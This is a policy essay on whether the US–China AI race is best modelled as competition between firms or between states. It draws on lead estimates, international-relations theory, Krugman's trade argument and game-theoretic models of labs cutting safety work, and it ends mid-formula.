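# Firms or States: Who the Competitor Is in an AI Race with China

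## The two descriptions of the AI race with China

The "AI race with China" usually means the competition between the United States and China to build, sell and use the most capable artificial intelligence. It comes up most often as an argument against slowing down. Some researchers and company heads want slower AI development so that safety work can keep up, and the common reply is that China will win if the US slows down. President Trump answered one call for a slowdown in September 2026 by warning that it could let China eclipse the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that with the US only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

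"China wins" can mean two things. One is that Chinese companies overtake American ones, for example if DeepSeek or Alibaba builds a better AI model than OpenAI and takes its customers. The other is that the Chinese state overtakes the American state by getting a military or economic advantage from AI that Washington can't match. The first reading uses the firm framing, which treats the race as a rivalry among American and Chinese AI companies. The second uses the state framing, which treats the race as a rivalry between the two governments and each government as a single actor. The framings differ in their unit of competition, meaning the actor that decides how fast and how safely to develop AI and that wins or loses the race.

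Either outcome could happen without the other. If Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released the world's best model and let anyone download it, American companies would lose business, but the Pentagon could run a copy just as the Chinese army could. Or every Chinese company could stay half a year behind while the Chinese government still got those slightly older models into drones, factories and missile targeting sooner than the American government did with its newer ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes roughly this "fast follow" plan to Beijing, in which China accepts a lag in models and aims to win on applications.

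People who make the argument often switch between the two readings within a sentence or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He ties the room for slowing to "the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and warns that "CCP-associated projects", meaning projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, would otherwise pull ahead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). The American competitor here is a set of companies, while the Chinese one is a regime or a "project", which could be a government programme or a private company with party ties. Elsewhere in the essay the Chinese competitor is plainly a firm, as when Amodei complains about copying by "companies in authoritarian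 countries" (quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). A policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026 also sets "companies in democratic nations" against the CCP.

Writers may mix the two descriptions deliberately. If they believe that the party can take whatever Chinese companies build, they have a reason to treat the party and the companies as one. But that belief is a factual claim about control and needs separate evidence.

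The word "China" makes it easy to slip between the two descriptions. The sentence "China is fighting to keep its access to advanced chips" covers smugglers who bring in some of the chips, companies that legally buy processors just below the American performance limit, and a government that pays for a domestic chip industry. It makes them look like a single agent with a plan. Americans make this mistake less often about their own country, since they know that Congress, the White House and the chipmaker Nvidia want different things. The shorthand is partly defensible, because companies pay taxes and hire at home, obey their home government and might hand it strategic technology in a war. A writer who relies on one of those links ought to say which one.

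*The Battle for Artificial Intelligence Supremacy*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in 2019, asked in its subtitle "Corporations or Countries?" and answered corporations. Following Kai-fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, it named seven competitors, with Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft on the American side and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent on the Chinese side, then narrowed them to Amazon and Alibaba. Yet much of its case for who would win concerned governments. Beijing was shielding its big companies from competition and working with Alibaba on running cities, while San Francisco had banned facial recognition and Washington was cutting research funds. The list of firms is also out of date, since it doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot, while the competing states are still the same two.

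### Labs, races and cut corners

A frontier AI lab is an organisation, nearly always a company, that trains general-purpose AI models at or close to the best level so far. The main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now also SpaceXAI). Among Chinese labs, 80,000 Hours distinguishes the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) from startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Moonshot is also a startup. Its Kimi K3 model ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

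On a strict definition of "frontier lab", no Chinese lab would have qualified for most of this period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Most writers use the term more loosely, for labs within about a year of the best, and Chinese labs are well inside that limit.

In a race, several actors want the same thing and being ahead is itself valuable, so each actor's best speed depends on how fast the others are going. The Americans and the Chinese may not be in the same race. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described American companies as competing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost. He said the Chinese aim to get free models that are good enough for many jobs to as many people as possible. If he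 is right, each side could achieve its aim without overtaking the other.

Cutting corners on safety means doing less safety work than a lab would have done without rivals. Competitive pressure covers both that reduction and any extra speed the rivals cause. A lab can shorten the testing before release, when staff and outside evaluators check whether a model will, for example, help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. It can also ship weaker safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, or release the model earlier, before fixing the problems that testing found. Early release is harder to undo when the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models.

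American and Chinese labs seem to differ in how quickly they release models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as often keeping their most capable models internal for months, and cites evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Release speed is only a rough sign of how careful a lab is, because a lab may also hold a model back if it lacks the chips to serve customers or wants to use the model privately first.

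The last term, the party-state, means the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. The party picks the people who run the ministries, the courts and the army, so distinguishing party from government is rarely useful. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek fall outside the definition, however much influence officials have over them.

### How large the American lead is

The lead is the time by which one side's best AI systems are ahead of the other's. Evaluators estimate it by taking the best Chinese model, finding when an American model first did equally well on the same tests, and counting the months in between. By that method, the American lead in late 2026 is probably six to nine months.

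The lower estimates of China's lag come from 80,000 Hours, which gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk, which gives six to seven. ChinaTalk adds about two months as a personal estimate, because the count starts from public release dates and misses the time that American models spend in-house. Ahmed (2026) also reported a lag of six to seven months, possibly widening to nine, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* on 27 November 2026. These figures agree partly because ChinaTalk and Ahmed both rely on Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one capabilities index. Using data from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

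A separate check comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method borrows from the scoring of school exams, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

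pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. Fitting this formula to the results gives each model a single score. DeepSeek V4 came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On this scale every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so a gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times better.

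DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only about two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 and 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the race, so its results call for some caution. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't tune a model to private questions they have never seen. CAISI's estimate therefore looks like the better one.

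Estimates of the gap vary more when they aren't measured in months. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May; Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. A month later, Ahmed reported scores of 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap in hacking ability is larger still. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models, and Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. At the other extreme, Stanford's AI Index found that Chinese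 models had largely erased the American advantage, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A percentage gap on one test is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time, since two models can have similar scores on a test that is fairly easy for both and very different scores on a hard one. A 3% gap on LiveBench is therefore compatible with an overall lag of seven months.

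Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. This figure is easy to misread because it compares models by how they were released, not by country. But if the leading open models in those months were Chinese, China's lag was then closer to four months than seven.

### What depends on the choice of competitor

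All of these estimates compare the best model from any American company with the best from any Chinese company. They don't measure a single firm's lead or a government's, and their implications differ under the two framings.

The state framing gives each side one rival, some months away, while the firm framing gives each lab many rivals, some of them very close. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier labs and a changing group of dozens in China. Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025 give an idea of the distances. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, and all three came out within about three weeks of one another. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the same weeks, scored 144.6. The nearest competitor to each of those three American labs was another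 American lab.

What the winner gains also depends on whether the competitors are companies or states. A company that wins gets customers, revenue and investment. So far that money has gone overwhelmingly to American firms. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A state that wins gets military strength and more influence over the rules other countries live under. Trump almost certainly had this second kind of winning in mind when he told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as The Korea Times reported.

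Who could enforce a common rule, such as a speed limit or a safety requirement, also depends on whether the competitors are firms or states. The US government could impose one on all American labs by law, and the Chinese government could do the same to Chinese labs. No authority stands above both governments, so a rule between them would require an agreement and some way for each to check that the other complies. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States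 was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

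## How to decide who the competitor is

Four tests help decide whether the competitor is a firm or a state. They concern control (who decides how fast to go and how much to spend on safety), stakes (who gains from winning and bears the loss), authority (who, if anyone, can impose a common rule on the competitors) and perception (whom rivals believe they are facing). The tests can give different results for the same actor because each determines a different part of a race model.

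The control test identifies the decision-maker, and a practical way to apply it is to look for the person who can change the release schedule. If a chief executive can delay a model for three months of extra testing, and no official can order an earlier release, the firm has control, even if the government pays some of its bills.

The stakes test is to list what each actor could win or lose. The gains and losses often go to different people. A lab that releases a model first collects the revenue, but if the model helps criminals shut down a power grid, most of the damage falls on people who own no shares in the lab and had no say in when it released the model.

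The authority test shows whether anyone can impose rules on all the competitors. This matters because a lab that would like to slow down, but fears that its rivals won't, could accept a rule that slows all of them. A Lawfare article describes China's registration system for generative AI as a gate that shuts out every firm that fails to meet the state's content and security standards. Officials with that power could probably impose a safety duty on all Chinese labs at once, but their authority doesn't necessarily give them control over when each lab trains its next model.

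Rivals react to what they believe about each other, whether or not it is true. A government that thinks a foreign company works for a foreign army will respond to the company's new product as it would to a new weapon.

Control and stakes matter most in choosing the unit of competition because they define it. The choice is easy when both point to the same actor, and otherwise it depends on what one wants to predict. For example, an American lab's executives might set its release dates, while its government could regulate it and its products worry the Chinese army. Someone forecasting the lab's next release should model the firm, but someone forecasting how the Chinese army will respond should model the state that the army thinks it is facing.

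### Choosing a level of analysis

Scholars of international relations have faced a similar choice. In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (1961), the political scientist J. David Singer pointed out that an observer can study either the parts of something or the whole, and has to decide which. He complained that his colleagues drifted between individuals, pressure groups, nations and the entire international system without noticing. Singer compared only the international system and the nation state in detail, but he said that many other levels were available, and his reasoning also applies to the choice between states and the companies inside them.

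Each level of analysis distorts the picture differently. Looking at the whole international system gives a simple model with wide coverage, but it treats states as identical, indivisible units and hides what happens inside them. Looking at a single nation shows more detail and lets an observer trace causes, but the observer tends to exaggerate how much countries differ. Singer warned that such observers credit their own nation with the virtues and its adversaries with the vices, and he found signs of this in American textbooks of the time. American writers may be doing something similar when they describe their own side of the AI race as a set of companies and the Chinese side as a regime.

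Singer compared choosing a level of analysis to choosing a map. The Mercator projection increasingly stretches distances towards the poles, and a polar projection stretches them towards the equator, so a navigator can pick the one that is accurate where the ship is going. Similarly, someone forecasting a lab's release date needs only a rough picture of the Chinese foreign ministry but a more accurate one of the lab, and the reverse is true for a diplomat drafting a treaty.

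Singer also had a practical rule that researchers should not change the level of analysis in the middle of a study. For example, a researcher might claim that the international system tends to split into two blocs when its two strongest members are in conflict, or that a powerful state in conflict with an equal will press its weaker neighbours to take its side. Both claims concern the same events, but they need different evidence, and Singer thought that researchers couldn't simply add them together. Writers on AI break this rule when they measure the American lead by comparing companies' models and then draw a conclusion about the military balance. To support that conclusion, they would also have to show how quickly each country's military adopts what its companies build.

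Singer thought a single model might cover two levels consistently, but he believed nobody had yet managed it. Nested competition is one such attempt, a model in which firms compete with each other while their governments also compete and set the rules the firms face.

A later paper, *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"* (2007), distinguishes the unit of analysis, which is what one studies, from the level of analysis, which is how one studies it. Scholars often confuse the two. A researcher could take a single lab as the unit and explain its speed by causes at the level of the international system, such as a government's fear of losing a war. So evidence that international rivalry affects a lab isn't enough to show that the competitor is a state.

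### When a state counts as one actor

The state framing needs a further assumption, which is that a government acts like a single person. Graham Allison examined this assumption using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, set out three ways to explain what a government does:

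- Model I, rational policy: the government is one actor that picks the best means to its goals.
- Model II, organisational process: the government is a loose collection of large organisations, and its actions are the output of their routines.
- Model III, bureaucratic politics: the government's actions are the result of bargaining among officials who want different things.

Allison illustrated the difference with a chess game that an observer sees only on a screen. The observer would naturally guess that one player is moving the pieces to win. The moves could also come from several organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who share the pieces and bargain over every move.

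Suppose the Chinese government restricted purchases of a foreign AI chip. Under Model I, an analyst would look for the national goal behind the restriction, such as building a domestic chip industry. Under Model II, the analyst would check whether a customs agency had applied its usual procedure to a new product. Under Model III, the explanation might be that officials responsible for chipmaking had won an argument with officials who wanted Chinese labs to have the best hardware. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the restriction came from an argument between officials, new officials could reverse it even if national strategy stayed the same.

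Allison's strict definition of a unitary national actor requires one set of goals, one set of perceived options, and one estimate of each option's consequences. He noted that this model resembles economists' theory of the rational entrepreneur, so treating a firm as the competitor relies on much the same simplification. A lab's investors, salespeople and safety researchers may disagree about a release date. But the simplification is probably safer for a lab than for a government, because a lab is smaller and usually has one chief executive who can settle the matter.

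The case for treating a state as one actor is strongest in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy told a small committee to drop all other work, and it spent most of a week comparing six options, from doing nothing to invading Cuba. Allison thought Model I worked best for decisions like this, made by a few people facing an extreme threat to the nation. But the committee still relied on other organisations for its estimates. The Air Force said it couldn't guarantee to destroy every missile, and the limited air strike some members had favoured grew into a plan for at least 500 sorties.

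Treating a country as a single actor is reasonable when a small group makes the decision, its members broadly agree on what they want, and the agencies below them carry it out. It also does less harm when the forecast is rough. Singer observed that a model needs less detail to predict than to explain, since anybody can predict that a nation will fight back when attacked without knowing how its government decides to.

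Most AI policy consists of budgets, chip licences and procurement decisions that many offices make over several years, which makes it unlike a crisis. Allison thought that government leaders "can substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organisations, and private companies are further removed from those leaders than ministries are.

Analysts disagree about how unified the Chinese side is. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, describes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, as a top-priority project within the party's increasingly centralised planning. It cites an August 2025 State Council plan that wrote related targets into national benchmarks. CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, met Chinese officials, military researchers and company executives and reported that China's leadership in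 AI is a large group with diverse views. The CNAS report is seven years old, and planning may well have become more centralised since. But a national target meets only the first of Allison's requirements, a common goal. Jamestown also mentions separate local initiatives in Beijing and the provinces, which suggests that several governments were choosing how to pursue the goal.

### Whether countries compete the way companies do

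A state can be the competitor only if it has something to win or lose. The economist Paul Krugman (1994) argued in *Competitiveness* that in trade it mostly doesn't. He was replying to politicians such as President Clinton, who had compared each nation to "a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". His argument has four premises.

1. A company has a bottom line and a country doesn't. A company that can't pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders goes out of business, while a country with a bad economy carries on existing.
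2. The trade balance can't serve as a country's bottom line. Mexico ran huge trade surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it and it had to pay interest on its debts. It began to run large deficits after 1990, when investors regained confidence. The surpluses were a sign of weakness.
3. A country's living standards depend almost entirely on its own productivity, and hardly at all on its productivity compared with other countries.
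4. One country's success needn't come at another's expense. Pepsi's gains are mostly Coca-Cola's losses, because Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers. But the big industrial countries are each other's main customers and suppliers, so growth in Europe gives American firms a larger market and American shoppers better goods.

Krugman tested the third premise with figures. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, the US would have to sell its exports ever more cheaply to pay for its imports, and the purchasing power of its output would grow more slowly than the output itself. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour of work grew by 1.85% a year and its purchasing power by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power. This was partly because exports made up only about 10% of the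 American economy, whereas a company like General Motors sells nearly everything it makes to outsiders.

Krugman concluded that the leading nations aren't in economic competition with each other to any important degree. For AI, this supports treating firms as the competitors wherever the prize is commercial. If Alibaba sold a better model than OpenAI, OpenAI would lose customers, but American hospitals and factories could become more productive by using it. Krugman's argument is empirical, though, and its data end in 1990. He allowed that trade could hurt a country in principle, so if AI services became a much larger part of what countries sell abroad, someone would have to check the figures again.

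ITIF (2011), an American innovation policy think tank, rejected Krugman's view and said that nations compete in innovation as well as trade. It cited its own ranking, in which the US came last of 40 countries and regions for improving its innovation competitiveness over a decade. The ranking shows that others were improving faster, but that doesn't much weaken Krugman's argument that faster improvement elsewhere does little or no harm to American living standards.

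A better reply is that military power is relative. Two countries that both become 10% richer are both better off, but if both double the size of their armies, neither is any safer. In Krugman's account of trade, a country's welfare depends mainly on its own capability. In a military contest, its security depends on something like the difference between its capability and its rival's, so any gain for the rival is a loss for that country. Krugman allowed for this reply, since he accepted that there is always "a rivalry for status and power" between countries.

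*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that if the US controlled such a system, China's security would suffer permanently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is more cautious, saying it isn't clear that a state could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way in every area of power indefinitely. It argues that the leading state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could accept, which is hard against a nuclear power.

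Even a modest improvement in finding targets or breaking into networks helps one army at another's expense, so the reply doesn't depend on the extreme case. But the reply applies only to uses of AI that affect military power. The same model might write advertisements for a shop, where the firm framing fits, and plan supply routes for an army, where the state framing fits.

### Whom rivals believe they are facing

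Patell and Guest suggest ways for the United States to convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Most of their proposals are aimed at the US government. They anticipate the objection that the government is the wrong actor because American companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build such AI.

One of their three replies is that the government can buy what it needs while the companies stay independent. It has already made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. Another reply is that the government and the companies may become more closely tied in future. Neither means that officials control how fast a lab moves today, because buying a product is different from running the company that makes it, and the closer ties are only a forecast.

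The remaining reply, and the most useful one here, is that even if the government and the labs had little to do with each other, adversaries might believe otherwise. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that surpassed human players at the board game Go. They quote Xiao (2025), who found in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities" and connected DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

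Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from around the time of AlphaGo's release in 2016 and used the synthetic control method to estimate the release's effect. With this method, a researcher builds a comparison case from a weighted mix of real ones, choosing the weights so that it closely follows the case of interest before the event. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Xiao found a significant rise in the Chinese military's AI publications and called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

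This is good evidence that a company's product can provoke a reaction from a foreign military. It is weaker evidence of what China's leaders believed, because researchers don't set national policy. The researchers may also have had their own reasons to present a foreign success as a threat, such as wanting more funding.

Beliefs like these affect decisions even when they are mistaken, but some facts don't depend on them. In Singer's example, someone who steps out of a tenth-storey window will fall whatever they believe about gravity, but their belief affects whether they step out. Likewise, the Chinese army's view of DeepMind could affect how much it spends on AI, but it wouldn't give the Pentagon any say over DeepMind's research.

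Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that American officials judge the threat from a Chinese technology partly by how far China's private firms are subordinate to the state and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. Since the 1990s, Washington had approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would significantly help the Chinese military. As officials found it harder to tell civilian from military uses, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country, including the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. Kot cautions that this is a single case study. If the argument is right, perceptions of the threat depend partly on how much control the state actually has, so a company that could show its independence might frighten foreigners less.

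### Four hard cases

The tests are easy to apply to a private company that sells only to consumers, or to a weapons laboratory inside a defence ministry. The table below gives the most likely answers for harder cases, though the details of a particular lab could change any of them.

| Case | Control | Stakes | Authority | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab that publishes its weights | The lab, until release | Mostly the lab; users everywhere share the benefits | Home government, until release | Varies with the lab's ties to officials |
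| State-funded research institute | Its director or a ministry | The state, plus the institute's budget and reputation | The government that funds it | Usually the state |
| Private lab with government-allocated chips | Split between the two | Mostly the lab | The government, if it allocates chips to every competitor | Often the state |
| Private lab selling to the military | Usually the lab | Both | Home government | Usually the state |

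A private lab that publishes its model's weights decides when to do so, and anyone with a copy can then remove the safeguards. The release may win the lab attention and customers, but it gives the lab's home state little advantage over foreign militaries, which can get the model too. Both control and stakes therefore suggest that the competitor is the firm. Foreigners may still see a state behind the lab. Cheung and Ho, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in March 2025, credited DeepSeek's success partly to decades of support from provincial, city and district governments. That support may explain why the company did well, but it isn't evidence that officials chose its release dates.

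Whether to treat a state-funded institute as the state depends on how much control the ministry keeps, not just on the funding. A ministry that can order a release next month still has control, but one that hands over a five-year grant and lets the director choose the projects has given up most of it, at least until the grant runs out. If the director is in charge, the institute fits neither framing well. It isn't an arm of the state in the sense that Model I requires, and it doesn't need profits to survive, so it won't release early for fear of bankruptcy. It might still hurry to beat a rival lab if its next grant depended on being first.

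When a government allocates chips, it limits how fast a lab can go, and the lab decides what to do within that limit. A lab might have 10,000 chips and use 1,000 for safety testing. If the government cuts its allocation to 8,000, the lab still has to choose whether to cut training or testing. Nested competition suits this case better than the firm or state framing alone. The government could also turn the allocation into a common rule by giving chips only to labs that pass a safety test.

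It matters which government allocates the chips. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, but the labs can look for other suppliers. According to an analysis from Harvard Kennedy School, Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of China's market for AI chips before the 2022 controls and nearly 50% three years later, and DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. As these substitutes improve, Washington will probably have less influence over how fast Chinese labs advance, while Beijing could gain influence if it decides who gets the domestic chips.

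Selling to the military is common, so it does not by itself make a lab an arm of the state. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 338 organisations that supply AI-related products to the Chinese military. Close to three-quarters reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of that group were founded after 2010. The companies reported their own ownership, so the figures may understate the state's role. CSET also found that research institutions with no well-documented links to the defence sector had won military contracts, which makes it harder for foreigners to rule out a military connection.

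For a lab that sells to the military, the result of the control test depends on how much the lab needs the contract. A lab that earns 2% of its revenue from the military can refuse a demand for faster delivery or weaker safeguards, but a lab that earns 80% probably can't. The state has a stake in both labs because their products can change the military balance. So an analyst could model the first lab as a firm when forecasting its safety spending and still count its products on the state's side when comparing the two countries' militaries.

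## Competition between firms and why it cuts safety

The usual explanation for why competition would lead a lab to cut testing that its managers want, and are free to do, comes from the economics of patent races. Suppose two drug companies are developing the same medicine, and only the first to finish gets the patent. A month's delay then costs a company far more than a month of sales, because it could lose the whole market. Each company hurries, and because both do, neither has much better odds of winning than if both had taken their time.

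Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s, first with companies that make a single investment decision and later with companies that watch and respond to each other. Racing to patent a medicine wastes some money on duplicated work, but patients get the medicine earlier. An AI race may be worse, because speed could also cause a disaster that harms the rivals and everyone else.

An AI lab is unlikely to patent an entire market, but it can benefit from being first in other ways. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, says a leader can keep its methods secret, sign up customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and get scarce chips and researchers before others do. But a company that comes second can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers want,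 and some economists think this is often the better position.

Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. But a Chinese lab that plans to offer a cheaper model six months after the Americans has little reason to skip tests to beat them, though it may still hurry to beat another Chinese lab with the same plan.

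### When safety becomes a collective action problem

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. For AI labs, cooperating means keeping up an acceptable amount of safety work, and they can still compete on everything else. As an invented example, suppose each of two labs expects these profits, in billions of dollars, after allowing for the chance of a disaster:

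| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 | 15 |
| Lab hurries | 65 | 40 |

Both labs would rather be careful and get 50 each than hurry and get 40 each. But a lab gets 15 more by hurrying if its rival is careful and 25 more if its rival hurries, so both hurry. They build more dangerous systems without either gaining on the other.

Askell and colleagues give a general condition for cooperation. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is the better choice when

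pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a is the lab's payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone hurries, and d if both hurry. In the example, no value of p is high enough. Now suppose a regulator fines any lab that hurries $20 billion. Then c falls to 45 and d to 20, and being careful pays if the lab is more than 50% sure that its rival will be careful too. With a fine of $30 billion, being careful pays whatever the rival does. So a moderate penalty can work if the labs trust each other, while a heavier one doesn't need trust.

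The formula also implies that labs cooperate more readily if they gain more from shared caution, lose less by being cautious alone, gain less by hurrying alone, or suffer more when everyone hurries. Close competition raises the gain from hurrying alone, since a lab just behind the leader might take first place by skipping one test. At the end of 2025, each leading American lab's closest rivals were other American labs, so by this reasoning it had more to gain against them by skipping a test than against a Chinese lab.

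Disagreement about the danger makes cooperation harder. A lab that thinks the risk is small sees little harm in hurrying. More worried labs know this and expect to be left behind if they slow down.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because the two labs compete only once. Real labs release models repeatedly, so if one cuts safety, the other can do the same in its next release, and that prospect can keep both careful. This protection would weaken if a single breakthrough decided the race.

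Some industries have managed to police themselves. American nuclear operators have an organisation that inspects plants, and Askell and colleagues report that it has a better reputation than a similar scheme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can punish companies.

### What restrains firms, and which restraints cross borders

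Drug companies race too, but they don't usually sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Several things make them bear this cost, and all are weaker for AI.

- Customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. But few customers can judge how safe a complex AI model is, and waiting for accidents is a bad way to find out if the first one could be catastrophic.
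- A damaged reputation costs a company future sales. But some harms, such as falling trust in what people read online, are hard to trace to any one company.
- Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they cause. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about the very worst disasters.
- Regulators can forbid unsafe products. But they find AI risks hard to measure, and companies may move to a country with looser rules.

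Which of these restraints reach a Chinese company abroad probably depends on whether it sells a service or publishes its model's weights.

| Restraint | Chinese firm selling a service abroad | Chinese firm publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Reach it, through lost sales | Weaker, since downloads bring in no money directly |
| Reputation | Reaches it | Reaches it, if it wants users for its next model |
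| Liability | Partly, if it has property that a foreign court can seize | Mostly falls on the companies abroad that run the model |
| Foreign regulation | Can shut it out of the market | Can bind local users, but can't recall the file |
| Chinese regulation | Reaches it | Reaches it until release |

If an American hospital runs a free Chinese model on its own computers and the model harms a patient, the patient can sue the hospital. Suing the lab would be much harder if the lab has no office or money in the United States. The hospital might then choose its models more carefully, which could put some indirect pressure on the lab, but only if the lab cares about American users.

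Foreign regulators have more influence over a Chinese company that earns a lot abroad than over one with mostly domestic customers, which loses little if a foreign government bans it. A foreign sales ban also affects only the finished product, so Beijing alone could stop a lab from training a dangerous model for use inside China.

### Gan's model of three competing labs

The economist Li Gan has tried to work out how much of the labs' speed comes from competition. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own computing power, or compute, which doubles every six months. It divides the compute among three uses:

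i + x + s = 1

Here i is the share that serves customers, x is the share for research into stronger models, and s is the share for safety research. Gan fixes s at 5%, so each lab chooses only x, and the rest goes to serving customers.

More research compute ends the takeoff period sooner, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace. Speed is dangerous because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a faster lab reaches each new level of capability with less of it. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down is also risky, because a lab then spends longer with each dangerous model in use.

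A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

Competition speeds labs up in two ways. First, part of the catastrophe risk from a lab's speed falls on others (the hazard externality). With three labs, each bears only a third of the industry's expected loss from its own speed. Second, a lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, since one of the three will win anyway.

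These forces determine how much safety a lab demands in return for a delay. It accepts one more month only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, which is roughly the total risk added up over the takeoff period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

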